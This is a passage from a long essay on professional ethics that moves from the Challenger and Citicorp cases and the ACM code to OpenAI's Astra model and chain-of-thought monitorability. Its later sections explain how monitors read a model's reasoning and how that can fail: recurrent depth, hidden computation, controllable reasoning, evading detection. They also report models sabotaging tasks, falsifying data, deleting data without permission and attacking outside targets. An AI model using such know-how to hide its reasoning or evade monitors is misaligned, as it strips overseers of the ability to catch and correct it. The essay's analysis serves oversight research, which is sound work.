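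The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials who made the final launch decision never learned of the argument. Mulloy regarded the matter as settled at his level. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

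Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, also warned NASA that morning about ice on the launch pad. Its representative said the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's managers did not take this as a "no", and the Commission agreed that the advice was ambiguous. The ice did not cause the accident, but the episode suggests that an engineer who wants to stop something should say so explicitly.

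Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the conference ended. The Commission learned of the conference from him, according to the Online Ethics Center. Boisjoly then gave detailed evidence that contradicted his managers. Thiokol cut him off from NASA and from the redesign of the joint, and colleagues shunned him. He went on sick leave in 1986 and did not return. The American Association for the Advancement of Science later gave him a prize for his honesty, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Roger Boisjoly* (2006). Thiokol demoted McDonald but reinstated him after members of Congress protested.

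### What the engineers' code requires

The best-known American code for the profession is the National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, last revised in 2019. Engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". An engineer whose judgment is overruled in a way that endangers life or property must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". The code also requires engineers to be loyal to clients and to keep their information confidential, except where the code itself requires disclosure.

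The society's Board of Ethical Review applies these rules to invented cases, one of which closely resembles the Citicorp story. In NSPE's *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy*, an engineer finds that an occupied building could collapse in a severe storm, tells the client and designs a repair. The board praised those actions but found that he and the city engineer had both acted unethically by agreeing to keep the danger secret for months while only an untested evacuation plan protected the public. On this reading, LeMessurier met only half of his duty, because the city officials he told joined in keeping the danger secret.

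Challenger is harder to judge by the code. Boisjoly notified his employer, and NASA's booster managers heard his objections directly. Whether he owed the warning to anyone else depends on who counts as an "appropriate" authority when the customer is also the government agency in charge of safety. The obvious candidate was Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich that night about the weather at sea but didn't mention the O-rings. To reach Aldrich himself, Boisjoly would have had to go around his company and Marshall. Boisjoly told the Commission that he saw no point in doing more, because managers have the right to hear an engineer and then decide. The code gives managers less discretion than that when lives are at stake.

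### Preventing harm or refusing to be part of it

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly when a person must go outside the chain of command. The most widely taught account comes from Richard De George, who developed it while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car with a vulnerable fuel tank. It treats whistleblowing as a way to prevent harm, and has five conditions:

a. The company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.

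b. The employee has reported the danger to her immediate superior.

c. If that achieved nothing, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

d. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.

e. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that this is worth the risk to herself.

De George's first three conditions make whistleblowing permissible. It becomes a duty only if the last two also hold, because he was reluctant to ask people to ruin their careers for nothing.

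If Boisjoly had telephoned Aldrich, or a newspaper, after the conference, the call would probably have been permissible. The danger was grave, and he had already pressed his case on the most senior managers in the room. He had not gone to Thiokol's board, but it would be pedantic to insist on that with about twelve hours left, most of them at night. It is doubtful that he had a duty to call. His evidence had just failed to convince the engineers and managers on the line, though they were hardly impartial, and he had little reason to expect a better hearing elsewhere. Thomas's testimony suggests that a call to the right person would have worked, but Boisjoly could not have known this.

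This exposes a weakness in De George's account. The people who most need to hear a warning may demand proof that the engineer has been asking for the resources to collect. By De George's reasoning, an employer that kept safety work short of data would reduce its employees' duty to speak.

Michael Davis proposed a different basis for this duty in 1996. He noticed that many celebrated whistleblowers prevented nothing, because they spoke after the damage was done, and he argued that their duty came from complicity. In his account, a person must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for a legitimate organisation that she belongs to voluntarily, and if she believes that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. These beliefs must be justified and true, but the duty holds even if she has no prospect of success.

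Under Davis's account, whether Boisjoly had a duty to object on the night before the launch depends on what he thought his managers were doing. He testified that they had made a very tough decision under pressure, which describes a bad judgment more than a moral wrong. If he sincerely believed this, he had no duty to object under Davis's account either. But in his later essay he called the private discussion an unethical forum. He also pointed out that the document Thiokol sent to NASA presented some of the reasoning as an "engineering assessment", although he says the engineers had made no such assessment. If he had recognised this as deception at the time, staying silent would have let Thiokol use his profession's authority, and arguably his own work, to support a launch he opposed. Davis's account would then have required him to object, however unlikely he was to succeed.

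The two accounts disagree most clearly about Boisjoly's testimony after the accident. Nobody could save the crew by then, and NASA had grounded the shuttles. A defender of De George could argue that later crews would fly on the same boosters, and that NASA needed to know how the decision had gone wrong as well as which part had failed. But an official inquiry was already looking for the cause, so it is hard to show that Boisjoly's evidence was necessary to prevent another disaster. On Davis's simpler account, Boisjoly had a duty to tell the truth even if it saved nobody. He was on Thiokol's own team investigating the failure, and if the company misled the public while he kept quiet, his work would help it do so.

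Davis's account also has a gap. Someone who stumbles on a danger in a project she has never worked on is not complicit, so under his conditions she would have no duty to report it, even if a single phone call would save lives. It seems better to treat complicity in a harm and the ability to prevent it as separate reasons for speaking up, either of which can be enough. A senior designer will often have both, because she can prevent a harm that her work helps cause.

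### What LeMessurier had that Boisjoly lacked

LeMessurier was the tower's system architect. He had designed its frame, he could tell the welders which joint to fix next, and the bank's executives believed him about the danger. But he could not order the repairs, because he did not own the building. Boisjoly had neither ownership nor rank. His managers at Thiokol could have stopped the launch by maintaining the company's objection, since Hardy had said he would not recommend launching over it, but they withdrew it.

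LeMessurier also had a stronger financial case for speaking up. He first estimated that the repairs would cost about $1 million, for a building that had cost $175 million and whose collapse would have been a catastrophe for the bank. Thiokol's managers, by contrast, faced an impatient customer and could hope that the seals would hold once more.

The repair depended on other people as well as on LeMessurier's conscience. His liability insurers agreed to pay $2 million, and the bank accepted that sum and did not sue, though by Morgenstern's account the final bill was at least twice as high. The insurers' representatives first warned him not to discuss the problem with anyone else, but their lawyers then brought in Leslie Robertson, an independent engineer. Robertson refused to count the concrete block as a safety device, called for evacuation plans and insisted on a check of the whole structure.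 LeMessurier had dreaded talk of evacuation, and on his own he would probably have repaired the joints with a smaller margin of safety during the work.

City officials, who could have punished LeMessurier, commended him and arranged for an inspector to certify extra welders quickly. Arthur Nusbaum, who managed the construction work, asked why anyone would speak up if the city destroyed an engineer who did. LeMessurier also had a licence, and he later told his students that it obliged them to look beyond their own interests and their clients' to society as a whole. Most US states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, and software engineers rarely need a licence either. Robertson admired what LeMessurier had done but doubted the claim that every engineer would do the same.

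Members of a profession have limited power to make up for this by agreeing among themselves. NSPE's code once banned competitive bidding, on the grounds that engineers who competed on price would skimp on safety. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in April 1978, a few months before the welders went to work on the Citicorp tower. According to NSPE (2026), the Court held that a private association could not restrict competition for this reason, and that safety concerns had to be addressed through lawful standards and regulation.

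## The ACM code of ethics and proposals to license AI engineers

LeMessurier believed that his engineering licence obliged him to look beyond his client's interests. Few people who build AI systems have such a licence, but they can choose to follow a code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional associations in computing, has had a code since 1972.

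### What the ACM code requires

The latest version of the code (ACM, 2018) replaced one from 1992. It requires computing professionals to avoid harm and, if they cause it by accident, to undo or reduce it as far as possible. They must also report any sign that a system could cause harm. If managers fail to deal with the risk, whistleblowing "may be necessary", but only after a careful assessment, because a mistaken report can also do harm. The engineers' code is firmer, since it requires an overruled engineer to notify someone when lives are in danger.

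The clause on evaluating systems requires "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must keep reassessing them while people use it, "or it should not be deployed". This applies to today's general AI models, which Olah described as partly mysterious to the people who train them. It also comes close to a duty to build in human oversight, because reassessing a system requires seeing what it does. But no clause requires a way to stop the system.

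The ACM code gives leaders greater responsibility and defines a leader as anyone in a group who has influence or has educational or managerial duties. That would cover most system architects. When a system has become part of society's infrastructure and no proper standard of care exists, the code gives computing professionals a duty to see that someone develops one.

ACM does not seem to have revised the code since 2018. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code in April 2026, partly because of the rise of AI, according to ICE (2026).

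### Who has to follow it

The code addresses "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", but ACM can discipline only its members. Under the enforcement procedures ACM had in 2022, the worst penalty is expulsion, which requires the votes of three-quarters of ACM's governing council unless the member accepts a smaller panel. Complaints must normally arrive within 180 days, and the proceedings are mostly confidential. ACM may also decline a complaint if the matter is already before a court or a government investigator, as a serious AI accident probably would be.

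Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, said that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous code, but that "It didn't happen a lot" (Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018)). In one public case in 2021, the council expelled Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering in Florida, and banned him from ACM's publications until 2036. Communications of the ACM's *Upholding ACM's Principles* reports that he had corrupted the review of papers for at least three conferences and had pressed a student to publish work that the student feared was wrong or falsified. A publishing ban can ruin an academic's career, but an engineer at an AI company could lose ACM membership and keep their job.

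### Does reading the code change anyone's decisions?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that it was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read eleven scenarios, most of which came from questions programmers had posted online, and chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

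The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software detected official tests and cut the cars' pollution only during them. Judging by the response counts, 21 professionals in each group, or 40% of all the professionals, were willing to write such software.

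The null result is weaker than it looks, because with about fifty professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. On a scenario about the responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code and 59% of those who did not chose the same answer. That difference could be chance or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the code added to general encouragement. A code gives an employee grounds to refuse an order, but the experiment could not test this benefit because it recorded what people said they would do, with no manager pressing them to do otherwise.

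Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. McNamara and colleagues cite older studies from other fields. Six of them found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two found no effect.

Real cases may have more influence than rules. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44, though students who follow the news may simply be more careful. In a related study, *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) had developers use RESOLVEDD, a method from business ethics for working through a decision, and found that the developers showed more responsibility even though they had no personal wish to use it. An oath would probably do less. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath" for AI engineers,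 like the one new doctors take, but doctors also work under licensing boards and malpractice law.

### Why medical ethics may not transfer to AI

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 public and private initiatives that had issued ethical principles for AI. Many had adopted principles similar to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacks four things that make such principles work in medicine: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history, proven methods, and accountability.

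A fiduciary duty is a duty to put another person's interests first, as a doctor must with a patient. AI developers still seem to have no equivalent of a patient. They work for companies whose formal duties are to shareholders, and the interests of customers, users and the people a system affects often conflict. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software developers, 14 of the 22 who put deadlines first said this priority interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first.

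Even a common aim may not be enough. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI tools against human trafficking, a field in which nearly everyone wants to end exploitation. One investigator was willing to use any data that might expose traffickers, regardless of the consequences. Another interviewee, whose organisation runs a chatbot for possible victims, wanted to hold as little data as possible because an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. Both want to help victims, so the difference between medicine and AI is probably doctors' duty to a particular patient more than their shared aim.

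Medicine's norms grew over centuries, often in response to atrocities such as the Nazi experiments on prisoners that led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never learn how their choices affected anyone. Their field now has its own cases to learn from, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. But medicine's disasters changed what doctors did because people drew specific duties from them, and ACM's code predates almost everything AI agents have done.

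Mittelstadt's complaint about methods was that developers have to decide for themselves what words like "fairness" and "dignity" require, although people reasonably disagree about them. This is less of a problem for human oversight, because engineers can test whether a stop command ends work already under way, as *AgentStripes* requires, without first settling such disagreements. They still have to decide which actions need a person's approval, and the profession can hardly compare their answers while companies publish so little about safety.

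Accountability has changed the most. Mittelstadt noted in 2019 that AI had no unified regulatory framework. The EU has since passed its AI Act, but the Act places its duties on providers and deployers, which are mostly organisations. Individual developers still have no licence that can be revoked, and no professional tribunal can discipline them.

Mittelstadt also warned that when companies commit to principles, they give lawmakers a reason not to regulate. If that happens, a weak code could leave the public worse off than no code.

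### Knowing what is right and being unable to do it

The trafficking study by Do-Ngoc and Carmel also describes "constrained action", in which someone decides what ought to happen but lacks the means to do it. One interviewee was building a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, and concluded that developing it required long contact with the people who would use it or be affected by it. The fellowship that supported the work provided no money, contacts or authority for this. The interviewee lost motivation, and the prototype remained unfinished. Another regretted not finding better ways to involve survivors in a project that analysed companies' statements on modern slavery.

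Others passed the responsibility on. A developer said that questioning the ethics of a technology's use is always up to whoever applies it, and an investigator left the final judgment to the courts.

Time and resources, experience of more than one profession, and a mandate helped people act. A research team with time for fieldwork decided against collecting workers' photographs because the risk to the workers was too great, although front-line staff wanted the photographs. A researcher in an international organisation could refuse to share victims' data with the police because the unit's official role was protection.

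The study is small, relies on people's own accounts and includes nobody identified as working at a frontier developer. Senior researchers at such a company have far more money to work with, and probably more influence. But a budget does not give them a mandate to put the public first, and they cannot grant themselves one. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) similarly treats whether to build a tool at all as a question of business ethics beyond the software developer's level. A junior programmer can fairly use this as an excuse, but it is a poor one for a system architect who takes part in that decision.

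### Norms and licences

The political philosopher Rob Reich wants the profession to supply this backing through shared norms. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), he compares AI science to a "late-stage teenager" with new powers and poor judgment. When a researcher edited the genes of human embryos in breach of limits biologists had agreed, other scientists shunned him, journals refused his work and China imprisoned him. Reich doubts that anyone could name an AI scientist whom the field has cast out over a model, and he thinks someone who built a system to predict criminality from faces would lose no professional opportunities. ACM's treatment of Li fits this view, because although it shows that computer scientists can ostracise a colleague, the offence was against their own conferences.

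Reich thinks prominent AI scientists should be the first to speak up for a code, because others look to them. He also wants outside auditors and review boards like those that approve medical research. He thinks ethical rules at a single company do little, since the bad practice continues elsewhere. Norms share some of this weakness, because ostracism has little effect on a researcher whose employer does not care what other scientists think.

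Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes to make AI engineering a licensed profession. Her opening example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out to diagnose or predict COVID-19. One review looked at 62 of them and found none fit for clinical use, and hospitals had already begun to use such tools. Sharma blames bad engineering and companies that reward speed. Her scheme has four main parts:

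a. Engineers would need standard training and proof of competence before they could build commercial AI products.

b. The profession would write technical and ethical standards for each field of use, and members would have to follow them.

c. Tribunals of fellow professionals would hear complaints and could take away an engineer's livelihood.

d. Engineers who fell below the standard of care, meaning the skill and caution expected of a competent practitioner, would be guilty of malpractice.

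The threat of malpractice is also meant to protect engineers. An engineer told to skip the safety tests could answer that obeying might end her career. Her employer could look for someone more willing, but that person would also need a licence and face the same tribunal. Licensing therefore weakens the replaceability objection in a way that a voluntary code cannot, and it would give engineers the mandate that the people in the trafficking study lacked.

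Sharma doubts that governments have the expertise to regulate AI design in detail. But only a legislature can forbid unlicensed people from building AI, so her scheme depends on lawmakers at the start. The scheme would be binding, and engineers would write its details.

### The industrial exemption

A licensing law can easily miss the people who matter most. American states license engineers mainly to protect people who hire them directly or who use the buildings and bridges they approve. States usually exempt engineers who design products for the manufacturer that employs them, on the theory that the company is responsible for the product. A carmaker's engineer can therefore usually design brakes without the licence required to design a bridge.

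A licensing law with the usual exemption for people who work on their employer's own product would exempt nearly everyone at a frontier developer. An optional licence would not do much either. American examiners introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because few people took it. Employers did not require the licence, and engineers had little reason to pay for it.

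### Objections to licensing

The legal scholar Bryan Choi has argued for treating software engineers as professionals in malpractice cases, but he doubts this suits AI engineers, whose field is young and has no agreed standards. Sharma replies that the lack of standards is why the field should become a profession, since professional institutions would force it to develop them. Her reply works for training and research but less well for punishment. For example, Carmichael's evidence that some architectures hide errors from a monitor is too new and narrow for a tribunal to discipline anyone who ignored it. A tribunal could more fairly start with precautions that are easy to check, such as recording what an agent does and making sure its stop button works.

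In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) was not sure that licensing was feasible yet. One of his readers pointed out that doctors and lawyers work among the people they serve, who can notice bad work and talk about it, while AI designers may have little or no contact with the public.

AI development teams often span several countries, and a company could move its work to one that requires no licence. A government could respond by requiring a licensed engineer to approve any model sold in its market, wherever the team worked. This would have little effect on a developer that could do without that market.

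Licences also keep people out. Established practitioners often run the licensing boards and can use them to limit competition, and some legal scholars compare them to cartels. Sharma answers that even the harshest critics accept licensing where the work takes great expertise, customers cannot judge its quality and mistakes affect the wider society. That is a good argument for licensing some people who work on AI, but not everyone who writes AI code. Many good developers trained in other subjects, and a general exam could shut them out.

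It would make more sense to license only the system architects who approve the design and release of the most capable models. This would keep few people out of the field and would reach those with the most control. But a handful of companies employ most of these architects, so tribunal members would often be judging a colleague or a competitor.

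## OpenAI's Astra model and the choice to keep reasoning readable

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is the kind of system architect such a licence would cover. In 2024 he and his colleagues made a design decision that helped the company's staff keep reading how its models reach their answers. In September 2026 critics accused OpenAI of endangering that ability through the design of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely released model.

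### How a model reasons in text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. It then adds the token to the text and starts again at the bottom of the stack.

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. To multiply 37 by 46, it might write that 37 × 40 is 1,480 and 37 × 6 is 222, then add the two to get 1,702. Developers teach models to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

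Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why overseers can learn something from a model's written reasoning. The first is that models sometimes have to write their reasoning down. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, results pass only from lower layers to higher ones. They can get back to the lower layers only as written text, so a model that needs a long series of steps has to write some of them down. The second reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. This gives weaker protection, because further training can change the habit.

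When a model misbehaves, its chain of thought often makes this explicit. Korbak and colleagues mention examples that included "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". An automated monitor, usually another language model, can read such text and block the action or alert a person. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of how well this works. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that were given only the model's actions and final answers.

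A model's written reasoning matters most when its action has an innocent explanation. A model that does badly on a safety test may lack the ability or may be underperforming on purpose, and its answers could look the same either way. Chains of thought also help after an accident. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading them was one of the only ways to piece together how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*).

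This kind of monitoring will still miss things, because a chain of thought is an incomplete record of what happens inside the model and some harmful acts need very little reasoning.

### Why grading the text can spoil it

When training scores a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, the model loses points for writing about cheating. It may then learn to leave the cheating out of its reasoning but still cheat. If training scores only the final answer, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent.

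The pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding brevity may lead a model to leave out important steps. Training that makes final answers look good can also affect the chain of thought, because the same network writes both. If the people who rate a model's answers can see its chain of thought, it may influence their ratings.

Developers have also graded the reasoning by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, discusses OpenAI's admission that automated graders had seen the chains of thought (CoT) of some recent models during reinforcement learning (RL). The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had done no damage. Anthropic had made the same mistake. Even when a company's researchers believe in a rule, somebody needs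 to check that the training code follows it.

### OpenAI's decision to hide the reasoning

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Pachocki (2026) writes that the company saw the potential of chain-of-thought monitoring while developing its first reasoning models. When it released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users because any offensive or embarrassing passage they could read would become a problem for the company, which would then be tempted to train such passages away. Pachocki says that OpenAI has since "strived" to keep to its rule of not supervising the reasoning, though there have been accidents.

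Pachocki admits in a footnote that a secondary motive was to prevent distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Rivals can copy a model's skills more easily if they can read its reasoning. He says monitorability was explicitly the bigger priority, but outsiders can't test this because either motive would have led to the same design.

Because OpenAI hides the text, users and most outside researchers have to rely on the company to tell them what the reasoning contains. Korbak and colleagues saw arguments on both sides and made no recommendation about showing it to users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) declines to recommend publication, for much the same reason Pachocki gives. The Forum is an industry body whose members also have secrets to protect, but the safety argument is sound enough without that motive. We would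 learn more from what a company does when readable reasoning conflicts with something it wants.

### What researchers from rival companies agreed

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* appeared in July 2025. Its forty or so authors, including Pachocki, worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, universities, and government and nonprofit institutes. They asked developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models), and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

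One of their examples was a new architecture that lacked a monitorable chain of thought. A developer might consider whether to go ahead with that design and, if it released the model, record the decision in the system card. In another example, a model became harder to monitor during training, and the developer might go back to an earlier version.

The authors did not want an absolute rule. They thought a developer might reasonably grade the reasoning if doing so made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor. They also worried that a firm promise to protect today's chains of thought could rule out better safety methods. This is a fair objection to any simple ban, but it leaves each company to judge its own trade-offs.

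In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum went a little further and advised developers, "all else equal", to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until researchers can learn as much by examining a model's inner workings. It calls the harm to monitoring "a significant con" of designs that reason without text. But the "all else equal" condition is rarely met when a design that reasons without text is cheaper.

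OpenAI had already found in 2025 tests that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger model that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". A company that accepts this tax while its competitors do not is in the same position as a mower manufacturer that fitted a blade brake before the rule required one.

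### How recurrent depth works

Suppose an ordinary model has 32 layers. Data passes from layer 1 through layer 32 and comes out as the next token. With recurrent depth, the output of layer 32 goes back into layer 1, and the same layers process it again before the model writes its next token. Two passes put the data through the equivalent of 64 layers, and eight passes the equivalent of 256. A person reading the chain of thought sees only the resulting token, however many passes the model makes.

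Researchers also call this design a looped transformer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, gives two examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44, and a version of ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Some designs loop only some of the layers, and others vary the number of passes from token to token.

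Looped models are attractive because they are efficient. According to Raschka, running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 separate layers, but needs about half the memory for weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The two claims are compatible if those studies compared models of equal ability, since Raschka compares models of equal depth.

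### Measuring what happens between tokens

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers a way to compare such designs. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable point and the next, counting only steps that must wait for an earlier one. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because the computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding 1,024 numbers in the same way takes only ten steps.

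The three Google DeepMind researchers calculated upper limits on depth for Gemma 3, a family of Google models that anyone can download. The limit was 4,490 steps for the smallest model, which has about 1 billion weights, and 11,662 for the largest, which has about 27 billion. A model 27 times as big was therefore only about 2.6 times as deep. Making a model bigger in the usual way adds depth slowly, while each extra loop adds the full depth of the looped layers.

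Redwood Research has since published a version of the measure with stricter rules about what counts as readable. It estimates the depth of each layer in a standard model from the length of the text and the model's width, which is how many numbers the model keeps for each token. With a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 82 steps per layer. The table applies the formula to the 32-layer example.

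| Design | Layers passed through before the next token | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, run once | 32 | 2,600 |
| 64 layers, run once | 64 | 5,200 |
| 32 layers, run twice | 64 | 5,200 |
| 32 layers, run eight times | 256 | 21,000 |

Redwood Research found no openly available model that writes out its chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000. A model that made eight passes through a fairly modest stack of layers would be deeper than all of them.

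The measure shows how much unreadable computation a design allows, which may be more than the trained model uses. It also does not account for whether training has made the written text misleading. Some designs get a high figure from long series of trivial operations, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in its definition.

Its great advantage is that a developer can work out the depth from the plans, before training begins, whereas Carmichael's monitors could detect a lost signal only in models that were already trained. A system architect who chooses a very deep design therefore can't easily claim not to have known how much it might hide.

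### The dispute of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made a similar charge in *Red Alert* (2026).

Pachocki replied the next day. He blamed "confused reporting" and wrote that the computational depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He agreed that monitorability was getting worse but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. TNW (2026) pointed out that people on both sides of the argument had co-written the 2025 paper.

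The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* makes the best case for calm. It argues that a model with 32 layers run twice is no harder to monitor than one with 64 layers run once, and may even be slightly easier, because shared weights limit what the second pass can do. On this view, the concern is depth, so a critic who objects to two loops should object equally to a model with more layers. That seems right for a model with a fixed number of loops.

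But Pachocki's figure is less reassuring than it appears. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot check the ratio or convert it into an actual depth. Redwood Research estimates that even a doubling of depth equals years of ordinary growth, though Astra came out more than three years after GPT-4. Raschka noted after the release that OpenAI had still not confirmed that Astra used loops at all, and a factor of two could also mean more ordinary layers.

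Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worried that the number of loops in a looped model might be easy to increase. An ordinary model's depth is fixed unless its developer changes the stack of layers, which usually means training a new model. A looped model might go deeper with little or no extra training. Huginn, an experimental model, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards. If Astra works this way, OpenAI could keep it shallow now and deepen it when a competitor catches up. Nobody has shown that it does, but because of this possibility, a statement about Astra's current depth did not settle the matter.

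Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute had a more basic objection. He had asked specialists in the theory of computation how much safety a limit on depth could provide, and they told him that the limit would have to be very low to help much. If they are right, even ordinary models may already be deep enough to do worrying amounts of hidden reasoning. Theory also supports Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because some planning problems probably need more steps than a shallow network can perform, but it doesn't show how many steps a dangerous plan would need.

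Many critics worried more about Astra's successors than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Research on looped models gives mixed evidence on whether they will. Huginn's average of 32 loops remains the highest among the larger experiments. Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest looped model described in the research literature by September 2026, used two. One team found that small models became unstable after a few loops. Very high loop counts may not be worthwhile, although the table shows that eight loops would be enough to make a significant difference.

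Adler's "redline" was an informal norm. The 2025 paper recommended that developers think hard about designs without monitorable reasoning, and the Forum only stated a preference. Neither document banned recurrent depth or set a maximum for it. If Pachocki's figure is correct, Astra still has to write down long reasoning, and OpenAI kept to the main purpose of both documents. But it did so through personal restraint, and Pachocki or his successor could choose a deeper design next year without breaking any promise that the public could enforce.

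### Better behaviour that is harder to check

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with test results that supported both the model's defenders and its critics. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Astra tended to write shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed, and some were almost empty. When it wrote longer ones, most of the monitorability gap with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, closed. Monitors given only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those also given its reasoning generally did worse.

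Astra had also become much better at working without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggested that it may have been able to manage tasks about ten times longer this way than before.

Another change was in controllability, OpenAI's term for a model's ability to follow instructions about how to write its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can change how it writes its reasoning on request might also be able to do so to mislead a monitor. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

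Six months earlier, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most models in that study managed to control their chains of thought less than 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning made them worse at it. Astra, by contrast, got better at it with reinforcement learning.

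When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. A specialised monitor that could see the whole record caught nearly all its sabotage attempts, but OpenAI's everyday monitoring system sometimes failed to treat them as urgent. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise reasoning it needed for a difficult task, and concluded that the danger was probably limited to simpler tasks. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* questions whether the tests justify such confidence.

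The same system card reports encouraging results on alignment, the extent to which a model acts as its developers and users intend. OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In a simulated research task run by the testing organisation Apollo Research, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts, and Sol in 36 of 100.

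These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Apollo found that Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and warned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about its alignment. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated security exercises with internet access that seemed accidental. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, compared with 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access.

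OpenAI's comparison of programming tasks has another weakness, because an automated monitor counted the misbehaviour. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor could have missed some of what Astra did wrong. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since many of the serious acts would show up in the record of Astra's actions. But better behaviour can't simply be treated as making up for weaker monitoring, because the evidence for it depends partly on that monitoring.

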